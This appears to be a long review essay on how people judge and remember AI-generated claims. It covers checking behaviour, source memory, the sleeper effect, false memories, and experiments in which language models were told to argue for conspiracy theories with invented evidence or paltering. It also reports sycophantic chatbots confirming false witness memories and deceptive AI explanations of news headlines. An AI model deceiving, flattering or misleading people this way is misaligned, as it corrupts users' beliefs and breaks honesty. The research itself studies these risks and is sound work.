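Whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some always checked and some never did. This is a bad sign, because vigilance should respond to the answer. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This correlation may reflect who chose which source.

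Fabricated references make checking harder still. A citation normally leads readers to a human author whose record they can examine, but Kubsch points out that an invented citation looks just like a real one. Kubsch cites a check by Ghareeb and colleagues, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated in research proposals that a frontier model drafted without grounding in the literature. Unlike fluency, though, a citation gives readers useful information once they follow it.

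### Who ought to be protected

Maynard expects people to be more vigilant when someone has explicitly warned them that the system may mislead them, when they know that a decision matters and think it over deliberately, or when they have repeatedly seen the system fail. Maynard also expects subject expertise and comparing the AI's answer with other sources to help. The experiments on checking only partly support these predictions. Liao and Sundar's warning icon did little, although it was a much weaker warning than telling people that an assistant is trying to deceive them. Yazan and colleagues found that other sources do not protect people who never open them.

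Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others. They use AI more, and they may trust themselves to notice its mistakes. A good programmer might catch every function name the AI invents but not notice that it has influenced which solutions he considers. Clever people are also good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Maynard cites work by Kahan and colleagues in which more numerate Americans were more politically polarised, apparently because they used their skill selectively.

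Maynard says that nobody has tested this idea with AI, and that experience could just as well make people better calibrated. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who understood chatbots better answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong, which counts against the speculation for factual errors. But the experiment used a quiz, which cannot show whether the same people let an AI frame their problems for them.

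### Why people argue less with an AI

Simply believing that a speaker is a machine can change how a listener behaves. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against each participant's initial position. People who believed they were talking to an AI used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

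Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying to change a machine's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was hard-coded or that it could not really hold an opinion. Consistent with this, the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants it could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer.

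According to the argumentative theory of reasoning, listeners test a speaker's case by raising objections, so people who argue less with an AI test its claims less. But Tomaino also thinks that people who argue become more convinced of the view they started with. People generally give too little weight to advice, and someone who listens to a well-informed AI instead of rehearsing his own opinion might end up closer to the truth. These experiments cannot settle which effect is larger, because they asked about exercise times, which have no known correct answer. The AI label may also matter less on other subjects. In the research behind PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, an AI changed people's beliefs whether or not they recognised it as an AI.

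Objecting to an AI's answer might not reveal much. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to validate a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. A person who stands by a claim under questioning risks looking foolish later, so his firmness is some evidence that he has reasons, but the model runs no such risk. Other models give way too easily. Maynard cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that training on human preferences leads models to agree with users who are wrong. A judge therefore cannot take either firmness or a quick concession as a sign of who is right.

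### Suspicion of AI

Not everyone defers to machines. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), which had a co-author at Google DeepMind, collected answers to 60 dilemmas from people and from two versions of GPT-3.5. The dilemmas ranged from whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer to whether to push a man off a bridge to save five people. Another 230 people then read a selection of the answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. Correct guesses earned a five-cent bonus.

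The raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. They judged by length, typing errors and use of the first person, and associated stiff phrases such as "it is appropriate" with AI. When the researchers shortened the older model's answers and added a few typos, accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), the published version of the work, also puts accuracy above chance but below 75%. Readers who want to hold AI to a special standard will therefore often apply it to the wrong texts.

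Raters agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who wrote them. Yet in the dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones. Garcia and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent bias against AI may arise because raters who liked an answer credited it to a human to avoid siding with a machine.

These results seem to contradict Tomaino's, but the raters read finished texts and could not reply to them. The AI advantage Tomaino found disappeared under similar conditions. Suspicion and deference may both be common, depending on whether people read a verdict or hold a conversation.

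Readers who defend themselves with general suspicion reject correct answers as well as errors. The more accurate the system is, the more correct answers they stand to reject.

### Visible errors and measured records

People can learn to discount unearned confidence. Kubsch cites work by Tenney and colleagues (2007) in which people preferred a confident source until it was shown to have made an error, then switched to the source whose confidence tracked its accuracy. The same could happen with AI if users notice its errors. If an AI is wrong in one claim out of 20 and its user notices one error in five, the user notices only one error per hundred claims. Users of a more accurate system would have fewer errors to learn from, and the remaining errors are likely to be the ones they are least able to notice.

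A model's record of past accuracy can be far more thorough than any person's, although, as Kubsch notes, a plain chat window doesn't show it to the reader. Before their experiments with people, Steyvers and colleagues gave two models 14,042 exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Testers can break down such results by subject and by the probability the model gave its answer, to check, for example, whether answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Because millions of people use copies of the same model, one careful test can serve all of them. For medical questions, Kubsch cites an audit by Draelos and colleagues in which physicians judged between 5% and 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients to be unsafe. A patient who knows that figure can judge a chatbot's answer better than one who relies on its manner.

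A record of this kind has to be kept up to date, since a company may replace the model it describes. It also covers a class of answers, so if a model is right about 90% of drug interactions, a patient still needs some other cue to tell whether a particular answer is right. A record of correct exam answers is evidence of competence, but not of honesty in situations the exam did not include.

Testers can only mark answers they can check. When a model knows more than they do, they have to rely on its record on those answers, and they can't tell from that record alone whether the model is equally accurate on questions they can't check.

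## Remembering which claims came from an AI

A model's measured track record helps people judge a claim only if they remember that the claim came from the model. Suppose a company admits in June that its chatbot has been giving wrong drug doses since March. Users must then rely on source memory, their memory of where they learned something, to tell which of the doses they remember came from the chatbot.

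*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out what is still the main account of how people identify where a memory came from. On this account, memories carry no label of origin, so people infer it from a memory's features. Memories of things seen or heard tend to contain more sensory detail than memories of things imagined, which tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers a news story with sound but no pictures, and so attributes it to radio rather than television.

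Most of these inferences are quick. In an encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell add that people reason more slowly when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, you may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, and then recall that Frank was out of town. Errors are more common when two sources are similar, when people were distracted as they took in the information, and when they have to answer quickly. The first two conditions seem to apply to chatbot answers, which are text on a screen, like web pages, colleagues' emails and the user's own drafts, and are often read in the middle of other work.

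When people can't tell where a memory came from by its features, they guess from its content. *Source memory for advertisements* points out, for example, that they may credit a statement to a left-wing newspaper simply because it fits the newspaper's politics. Guessing this way works as long as sources say the kind of thing people expect from them. Someone who expects an AI's errors to be absurd will probably credit a sensible-sounding error to somebody else.

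Mermelstein found that people remember the sources of counterintuitive ideas better, and this advantage seems to last, at least when the source is a speaker. In an experiment that tested people after 20 minutes and again after 48 hours, these ideas stayed linked to their speakers better than to places. That helps people keep track of a speaker who says outlandish things, but a well-informed machine's mistakes may sound ordinary.

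People also confuse what they heard with what they inferred. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, they often remember hearing that he broke it. This confusion could weaken the protection that arguments give to sceptical listeners. When Barbara mentioned Steve's trips to New York, Andy inferred that Steve might have a girlfriend there. His memory of that conclusion will contain traces of his own reasoning, so he may later remember it as his own idea, although Barbara chose the premises.

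### Whether distrust wears off

If a listener remembers a message but forgets that it came from a dubious speaker, he should come to believe it more over time. Psychologists call this the *sleeper effect*. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield reported it in 1949, after comparing American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who hadn't. The two groups' opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it.

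*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets that measured people's agreement with a message soon after they received it and again later, typically after two or three weeks. Among people who had a reason to doubt the message, agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations. But it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so on average doubted messages showed no sign of gaining from forgetting. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The gap between trusted and doubted sources therefore narrowed, mostly because people stopped giving the trusted ones extra credence.

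Messages that readers doubt at first can become more persuasive over time under narrow conditions. The arguments have to be persuasive, and the reason for doubt has to come after the message and initially cancel most of its effect. Readers also need the ability and motivation to think about what they read. One experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues used an argument against the four-day working week. When the disclaimer came after the argument, agreement later rose by 0.23 standard deviations for a short version and 0.30 for a long one. When the disclaimer came first, agreement fell by 0.08. Bergstrom (2012), in the dissertation *Epistemic Vigilance: The Error Management of Source Memory and Belief*, considers these conditions so contrived that we can learn little about everyday life from the effect.

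It is also unclear whether people forget the source. Hovland and Weiss found in 1951 that people could still name the untrustworthy sources when asked. They concluded that the source stays in memory but no longer comes to mind along with the message. If so, a reminder should bring the distrust back. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some people of the source just before the second test. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those people and rose by 0.11 among the others. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

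In one respect, this evidence is fairly reassuring about chatbots. Users normally know that they are talking to a machine before they read its answer, and a sleeper effect seldom occurs in that order. Users may also feel little distrust of a fluent and friendly answer to begin with, which would leave little to wear off. The risk is greater when a reader finishes a persuasive report and only then finds a line disclosing that an AI wrote it.

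### Mistaking a chatbot's ideas for one's own

In the sleeper effect, a listener forgets which other person made a claim. People who write with a chatbot can also mistake its contributions for their own. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this with 184 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants worked on eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and produced five short ideas for each, with a sentence explaining every idea. They came up with half the ideas and wrote half the sentences themselves, and a chatbot supplied the rest. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said which they remembered and where each idea and sentence had come from.

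The researchers' estimates of how often participants got the source right were as follows.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants who had written up a chatbot's ideas in their own words claimed about 62% of those ideas as their own, so they did worse than if they had tossed a coin. They also claimed 92% of the ideas that really were their own. The impression "I thought of that" was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely for their own ideas as for the chatbot's, which makes it very weak evidence of where an idea came from.

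The design of the test partly explains this. The second session showed participants the sentences but not the original ideas, and 58% of participants said they had used writing style as a clue. A sentence in their own style suggests that the idea was theirs too. But people outside the laboratory are in much the same position, since they usually see an idea again in the words they last gave it. Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing. They estimated that participants remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62% of the sentences, and guessed the rest. The model did not fit the data perfectly, so these figures are rough averages.

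Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. They rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 for chatbot ideas they had written up themselves and 85 for work that was entirely their own, but their accuracy in identifying the source of the idea differed by 55 points between the two. For the chatbot ideas, more confident participants were, if anything, slightly less likely to be right.

These were suggestions for solving social problems, not factual claims that might be false. Fewer than one participant in ten guessed that the second session would test their memory, and a reviewer who knows that the source will matter might pay more attention to it. Still, someone who mistakes a chatbot's idea for his own will not check its source, because he doesn't think it came from elsewhere.

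### False memories after a conversation

Chatbots can also change what people say they saw. Elizabeth Loftus showed in the 1970s that people sometimes remember information from an interviewer's questions as part of the event. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, had 200 people watch a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to a memory test. The other groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", but the robbers had come on foot.

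One group answered these questions on an online form, and another answered them in a chat with a scripted chatbot. A third group talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer, and the researchers had instructed it to agree. When someone said yes to the question about the camera, it praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle.

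On the five misleading points, people who had answered no questions gave false answers 11% of the time, compared with 22% after the form, 27% after the scripted chatbot and 36% after the chatbot that agreed with them. The difference between the form and the scripted chatbot was not statistically significant, so the chat format seems to have mattered less than the agreement and the added detail. A week later, people who had used the agreeing chatbot still gave false answers 37% of the time, and they were more confident in their false memories than people who had answered no questions. But that group's rate had risen to 20%, which cut the gap from about 26 points to 16.

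The experiment had no human interviewer who flattered witnesses in the same way, so it cannot show that a machine misleads witnesses more than a person would. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a social robot's false information distorted memory about as much as a person's did. Some participants may also have believed the "police chatbot" without misremembering the video. Most chatbots are not instructed to confirm whatever a witness says, although training on human approval pushes models towards agreeing with users who are wrong.

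### A judge who works with an AI for months

A reviewer might use the same model every day to help assess technical reports. She can judge whether its new claims are plausible only by comparing them with what she already believes, and more and more of those beliefs will have come from the model. If she forgets which ones, she may mistake the model's consistency with itself for independent confirmation.

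Suppose a person starts with even odds on a claim, and the model is four times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false. The model's first assertion should move her odds to 4 to 1. If the model would repeat itself whether or not the claim is true, hearing it again next month should not change those odds. But if by then she thinks she already knew the claim from an independent and equally good source, she will multiply by four again and reach 16 to 1. She will then put her chance of being wrong at 1 in 17, when it should be 1 in 5.

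Forgetting also makes it hard to undo a mistake. If the reviewer learned that the model was unreliable on some topic, she might try to withdraw everything it gave her. If she had written up 100 of its ideas in her own words and remembered their sources as well as Zindulka's participants did, she would find about 38. She would also discard about eight of every 100 ideas she had thought of and written up herself. Her memory might be better than this for factual claims, or worse after several months.

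A complete transcript would help her a lot, because it shows which claims came from the model and when. But she has to think to open it, and the confidence ratings suggest that she will often feel sure when she is wrong. A keyword search will also miss ideas she has rephrased and conclusions she drew from the model's premises. Software that records AI contributions while people write can catch more. Zindulka and colleagues describe one such tool, HaLLMark, which keeps a history of the user's prompts and the AI's contributions.

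Summaries are a poor substitute for the transcript because they can omit where a claim came from. Many AI assistants condense conversations into notes for later use, and a note that records a dose may leave out that the user was only repeating what a friend had said. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) cites work by Kwon in which a model whose notes had lost their sources gave confident wrong answers where it would otherwise have declined to answer. An error in such notes can be corrected only while its source survives. Some memory products turn conversations into standalone facts, while others store every turn word for word, which takes more space but preserves who said what.

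Provenance labels tell readers that an AI wrote a text, but they don't necessarily make readers more careful. In an experiment reported in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people read AI-written dialogues, some accurate and some pseudoscientific. About 62% recognised that an AI was involved, but recognising this did not correlate with how credible they found the dialogue. These readers were guessing, and an explicit label might have more effect, since Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with moral judgements that they attributed to an AI.

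Research on the sleeper effect gives some reason to put the label before the text and to show it again when the judge decides. This could make her sceptical again if she had stopped being so, but the label is the same on the model's true and false claims, so it can't help her tell them apart.

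## Conversations that argue for and against conspiracy theories

Readers who cannot identify an AI's false claims from its manner or a label can still check whether a claim fits what they already know. If this plausibility check works on AI, a model arguing for a falsehood should persuade people less than one arguing for the truth.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One chose the theory that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. A model condensed each theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 went on to the experiment. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2%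 as true.

Participants then discussed their theory in writing with a language model, typically for five to ten minutes. The researchers had told the model to argue as persuasively as it could, either that the theory was true (they call this "bunking") or that it was false. In three of the four experiments, both instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The consent form warned all participants that some information might be inaccurate.

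### Equal persuasion in both directions

In the first experiment, people talked to GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily and tried to do so in 97% of conversations. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards. The table shows the average change in belief and, for conversations in which the model argued for the theory, the share of its supporting claims that a fact-checking system rated false.

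| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

For both versions of GPT-4o, the difference in persuasive effect between arguing for and against conspiracy theories was too small to distinguish from chance. The newer models differed in which direction worked better, but all of those in the table were fairly effective at promoting falsehoods. There is also no sign that people penalised models for lying more. Claude's share of false claims was about half of Gemini's, and it raised belief by more, but three models are too few to show a pattern.

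People also thought well of the AI that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory. They said it told them more that was new to them, and found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI in general also rose slightly more. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is partly because participants had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so an AI that argued against the theory was challenging their judgement.

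### What the participants had to check against

The plausibility check was of little use in this experiment because the participants' existing beliefs didn't settle whether the theory was true. The researchers wanted people who were unsure, since committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways and comparing them would have been misleading.

A model can also make claims about subjects on which its listener has no beliefs. Suppose it says that a laboratory found unusual levels of aluminium in a county's rainwater in 2008. Lucy's remark about Gil's age contradicted something you knew about medical training, but hardly anyone knows anything about that county's rainwater. The claim wouldn't contradict anything the listener believes, whether it was true or invented, so the lack of a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of about 1. GPT-4o made about a dozen specific, checkable claims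 in each conversation, and participants had a few minutes to consider them.

If this explanation is right, the truth should gain an advantage when listeners know more, or at least when they have firmer beliefs. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of these with an adviser, usually a language model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it.

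Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant. They estimated that people who had rated their confidence at 50 out of 100 switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. For people who had rated theirs at 90, the figures were 77% and 60%. Being persuaded was therefore almost no evidence that the AI was right in the first group, and weak evidence in the second, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

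This result suggests that confident listeners use what they know to test the reasons they hear, much as the argumentative theory of reasoning would predict. Stubbornness alone would have made them resist true answers as much as false ones. The advantage also depended on hearing an argument. When the AI merely stated an answer, people were no more likely to accept a true one than a false one.

This defence may work less well on AI than on people. In one of the experiments, some participants had another participant as their adviser instead of a model. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for the model. The difference between human and AI advisers could be due to chance. But the human advisers were least persuasive when they had to argue for a false answer that they believed was false,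 and a model seems to find this less difficult.

Two further findings suggest that confidence offers limited protection. The questions were tricky, and 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also didn't seem to become warier of an adviser that had been wrong. Sperber and colleagues expect an implausible claim to lower trust in whoever makes it. Yet in an experiment where nobody told participants the right answers, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of them out of a right answer they were very sure of, compared with 38% for an AI that had been right four times. The difference was not significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

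### Which ingredients change people's minds

Participants might have deferred to the AI because of what they thought it was, or because it was friendly, rather than because of what it told them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these possibilities in two experiments with 2,193 people who believed a conspiracy theory. The researchers started with a conversation known to reduce belief and removed one element at a time.

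In the first experiment, participants' average confidence in their theory was 82 out of 100. The standard conversation with GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points. The researchers then told some people that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. In other versions they told the model to inform rather than persuade, or to be as brief as possible, which halved the length of its answers. None of these changes made a clear difference, and belief fell by 9.1 to 13.8 points.

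The only change that mattered much was telling the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. Belief then fell by just 3.8 points. The model still said the theory was false, but it used analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

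In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message written for the individual believer lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated. Belief fell slightly more among people who trusted AI more, but it also fell among those with below-average trust. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so a warning or a friendly tone may have had a small effect that it missed.

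These results fit Grice's remark that an argument is supposed to persuade through its premises, not through trust in the speaker. They would be very good news if people could tell which premises were true, but the misleading models in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments also made plenty of specific claims, many of them false, and persuaded people about as well. Listeners seem to respond to whatever looks like evidence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) likewise reports that answers with more citations, key facts and statistics changed people's beliefs more, and that people who were less certain at the start changed their beliefs more. Research on political persuasion by AI also suggests that factual claims are important.

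Honest speakers can run out of facts, though, which can put them at a disadvantage against speakers who are free to invent evidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had a model argue against conspiracy theories in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an unrelated chat, these conversations lowered belief by about 7 points in each case. That is roughly half the effect of the standard conversation in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, although the comparison is loose because the participants and theories differed. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on evidence and more on advising caution.

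### How true statements can mislead

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its arguments against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points instead of 11.9. The researchers did not register this experiment in advance and treat its results as exploratory, but the effect is large.

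Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but kept only 64% of its former effect. The failures to argue for the theory and the weaker effect in the remaining conversations seem to have contributed roughly similar amounts to the drop.

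So a model that sticks mostly to the truth can still lead people towards a false conclusion. Doing this deliberately is called *paltering*. Barbara did something like it when she mentioned Steve's trips to New York and left out his mother. Conspiracy theories offer many opportunities to palter. The American flag on the moon really does stand out from its pole as though in a breeze, and someone who hears only this may start to wonder whether there was air around it. In *Just the Facts*, the model supplied the missing fact that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge.

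A listener who checks each statement about the flag will find that it is true. She will notice the problem only if she knows about the rod or suspects that something has been left out. Counting the facts in favour of a theory doesn't help much either, because a model that knows a vast number of facts can find several that seem to support almost any theory. The listener is therefore nearly as likely to be shown five such facts if the theory is false as if it is true, unless the model also has to show her the facts against it.

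The first two experiments suggest that lies were not essential to persuade people, even when the model was free to tell them. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the conspiracy theory raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments, close to the overall averages. The experiments did not assign participants to accurate or inaccurate conversations, so other differences between the groups may have affected these results.

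In the fourth experiment, one model, GPT-5.2, resisted without any special instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This protected listeners, but the protection came from the model. People who talked to Claude, Gemini or Grok did not have it, and their own judgement did not make up for it.

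### Where the truth did better

David Rand, a co-author of all three conspiracy studies, still thinks that evidence favours the truth here. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview carried by To Vima, that most conspiracy theories "are highly implausible and just don't make sense", and that people who hear the true account tend to find it makes more sense.

The large changes in belief give this view some support. In the first experiment, belief fell by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory, and rose by at least 40 points in 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The fourth experiment also found more large changes towards the truth. Perhaps a good explanation can lead someone to reject a whole theory, while a misleading one usually just makes it seem a bit more likely. The scale may account for some of the difference, however. Average belief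 started at about 55, so a 40-point rise would take a typical person all the way to 95, while a 40-point fall would take them only to 15.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22 points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

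This is encouraging for anyone worried about what circulates online. But it probably doesn't mean that people had seen through the AI, because most of these models had raised their belief considerably. The difference in sharing also appeared among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading something that may be false, which can damage their reputation. A person who rates an AI's answers in private doesn't face that risk.

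Finally, the false beliefs were easy to correct. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and had them talk to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The belief of the person who was unsure about chemtrails rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second.

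Such a large swing in both directions is a little worrying. It could mean that people recognise the better case once they have heard both sides, or that they go along with whichever well-informed speaker they heard last. It is unclear which explanation is right, because no group in the experiments heard an honest AI first and a deceptive one second. The correction also depended on somebody knowing that the first AI had lied.

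### Whether humility protects people

Some people may check what they read more carefully than others. Marcin Rządeczka and colleagues looked for this difference in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, a study of 99 Polish university students. *Intellectual humility* means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and being open to changing one's mind. The students filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "My views about health could be just as wrong as anyone else's". Each then read one of three dialogues written by GPT-4, in which an AI assistant gave advice about exercise and mental health.

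The first dialogue was accurate. The second made unsupported claims, for example that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The third described imaginary processes, including electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles that realign neural pathways. On a scale from 1 to 7, students gave the three dialogues average credibility ratings of 5.3, 3.7 and 3.4. They noticed that something was wrong with the second and third, but the difference between those two ratings was not statistically significant.

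Students who scored higher on humility found the pseudoscience less credible. The correlation was −0.39 for the second dialogue and −0.46 for the third, but close to zero for the accurate one. If this holds up, humility helps people tell sound output from unsound, which Kubsch calls sensitivity. General suspicion would have lowered ratings of the accurate dialogue too.

The evidence is thin, though. Only 33 students read each dialogue, and the correlations for the accurate and most extreme versions did not differ significantly when compared directly. Combining the two pseudoscientific groups did produce a significant difference, which Rządeczka and colleagues call suggestive rather than conclusive. Because there was only one dialogue of each kind, the result may also depend on peculiarities of the text. And unlike the Americans who wrote posts about conspiracy theories, these students were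 not significantly less willing to share the false material than the accurate material.

It is also unclear whether humility itself caused the result, because the researchers did not measure literacy or numeracy, and humble students may simply have understood more about health. Thinking of oneself as knowledgeable is probably not enough to resist persuasion. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more accurate answers at first but were no harder to talk out of them. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant, though the experiments did not show that these people resisted false answers more than true ones.

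## Spotting bad reasoning in AI explanations

Kubsch imagines a student asking an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. A correct answer is that the ball deforms when it hits the floor, which turns some of its kinetic energy into heat and sound and leaves less to lift it back up. A plainly wrong answer is that each bounce uses up some of the energy. A third answer, which sounds more learned but is also wrong, is that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so by the work-energy theorem a little of its kinetic energy dissipates on each ascent.

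A student who has learned that energy is never destroyed can settle the first two cases almost without thinking, because the question brings that principle to mind. The first answer fits the principle, since it accounts for where the energy went, and the second conflicts with it. The third answer doesn't obviously conflict with anything the student is thinking about. The theorem is real, and gravity does do negative work on a rising ball. To find the mistake, the student has to remember that gravity does an equal amount of positive work on the way down. If a ball of mass *m* rises to a height *h* and falls back, gravity does work of −*mgh* on the ascent and +*mgh* on the descent, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The total is zero, so gravity can't be the reason the next bounce is lower.

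Someone who has forgotten the theorem could reach the same conclusion from everyday experience. If a ball permanently lost energy by rising, one thrown straight up would return to the hand noticeably slower than it left. But a question about bouncing doesn't prompt people to think about what happens when they catch a ball.

Even in the easy cases, a student's judgement depends on what they already believe. Many people think that energy gets used up, so they would accept the second answer and might doubt the first. Kubsch thinks a student may sense that the third answer doesn't connect with anything familiar. The sensible response is to think more widely, or to leave the matter open and ask someone who knows. The risk is that the student accepts the answer because of its terminology.

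The third answer fails a coherence check as well as a plausibility check, because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. Negative work by gravity turns kinetic energy into potential energy rather than dissipating it, but only someone who knows some physics can see this. A listener who doesn't know the subject can catch only gaps in an argument that show in the ordinary meaning of the words.

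### What invalid explanations do to belief

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap of this more visible kind. A chatbot defends the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis by saying that two manufacturing processes, lyophilization and chromatography, add to greenhouse gas emissions. A reader who has never heard of either process can still notice that adding to emissions doesn't make vaccine production the leading cause. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically invalid if it could be true while the AI's verdict was false.

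In one experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI gave its verdict, and participants could revise theirs. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Everyone received some honest feedback and some deceptive feedback, which called true headlines false and false headlines true. The researchers generated the explanations by having GPT-3 complete sentences beginning "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They checked the facts and logic by hand, and kept roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid explanations.

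Their regression implies these average ratings after the feedback:

| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict with a reason | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with a reason | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict alone caused most of the shift toward wrong beliefs. Adding a reason moved belief about another quarter of a point in the same direction, enough that participants rated false headlines slightly higher than true ones.

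Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings by an average of 0.68 points, compared with 0.39 for honest ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or more emotional. Another possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change ratings. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. In the conspiracy experiments, where participants started near the middle of the scale, true and false arguments were about equally persuasive.

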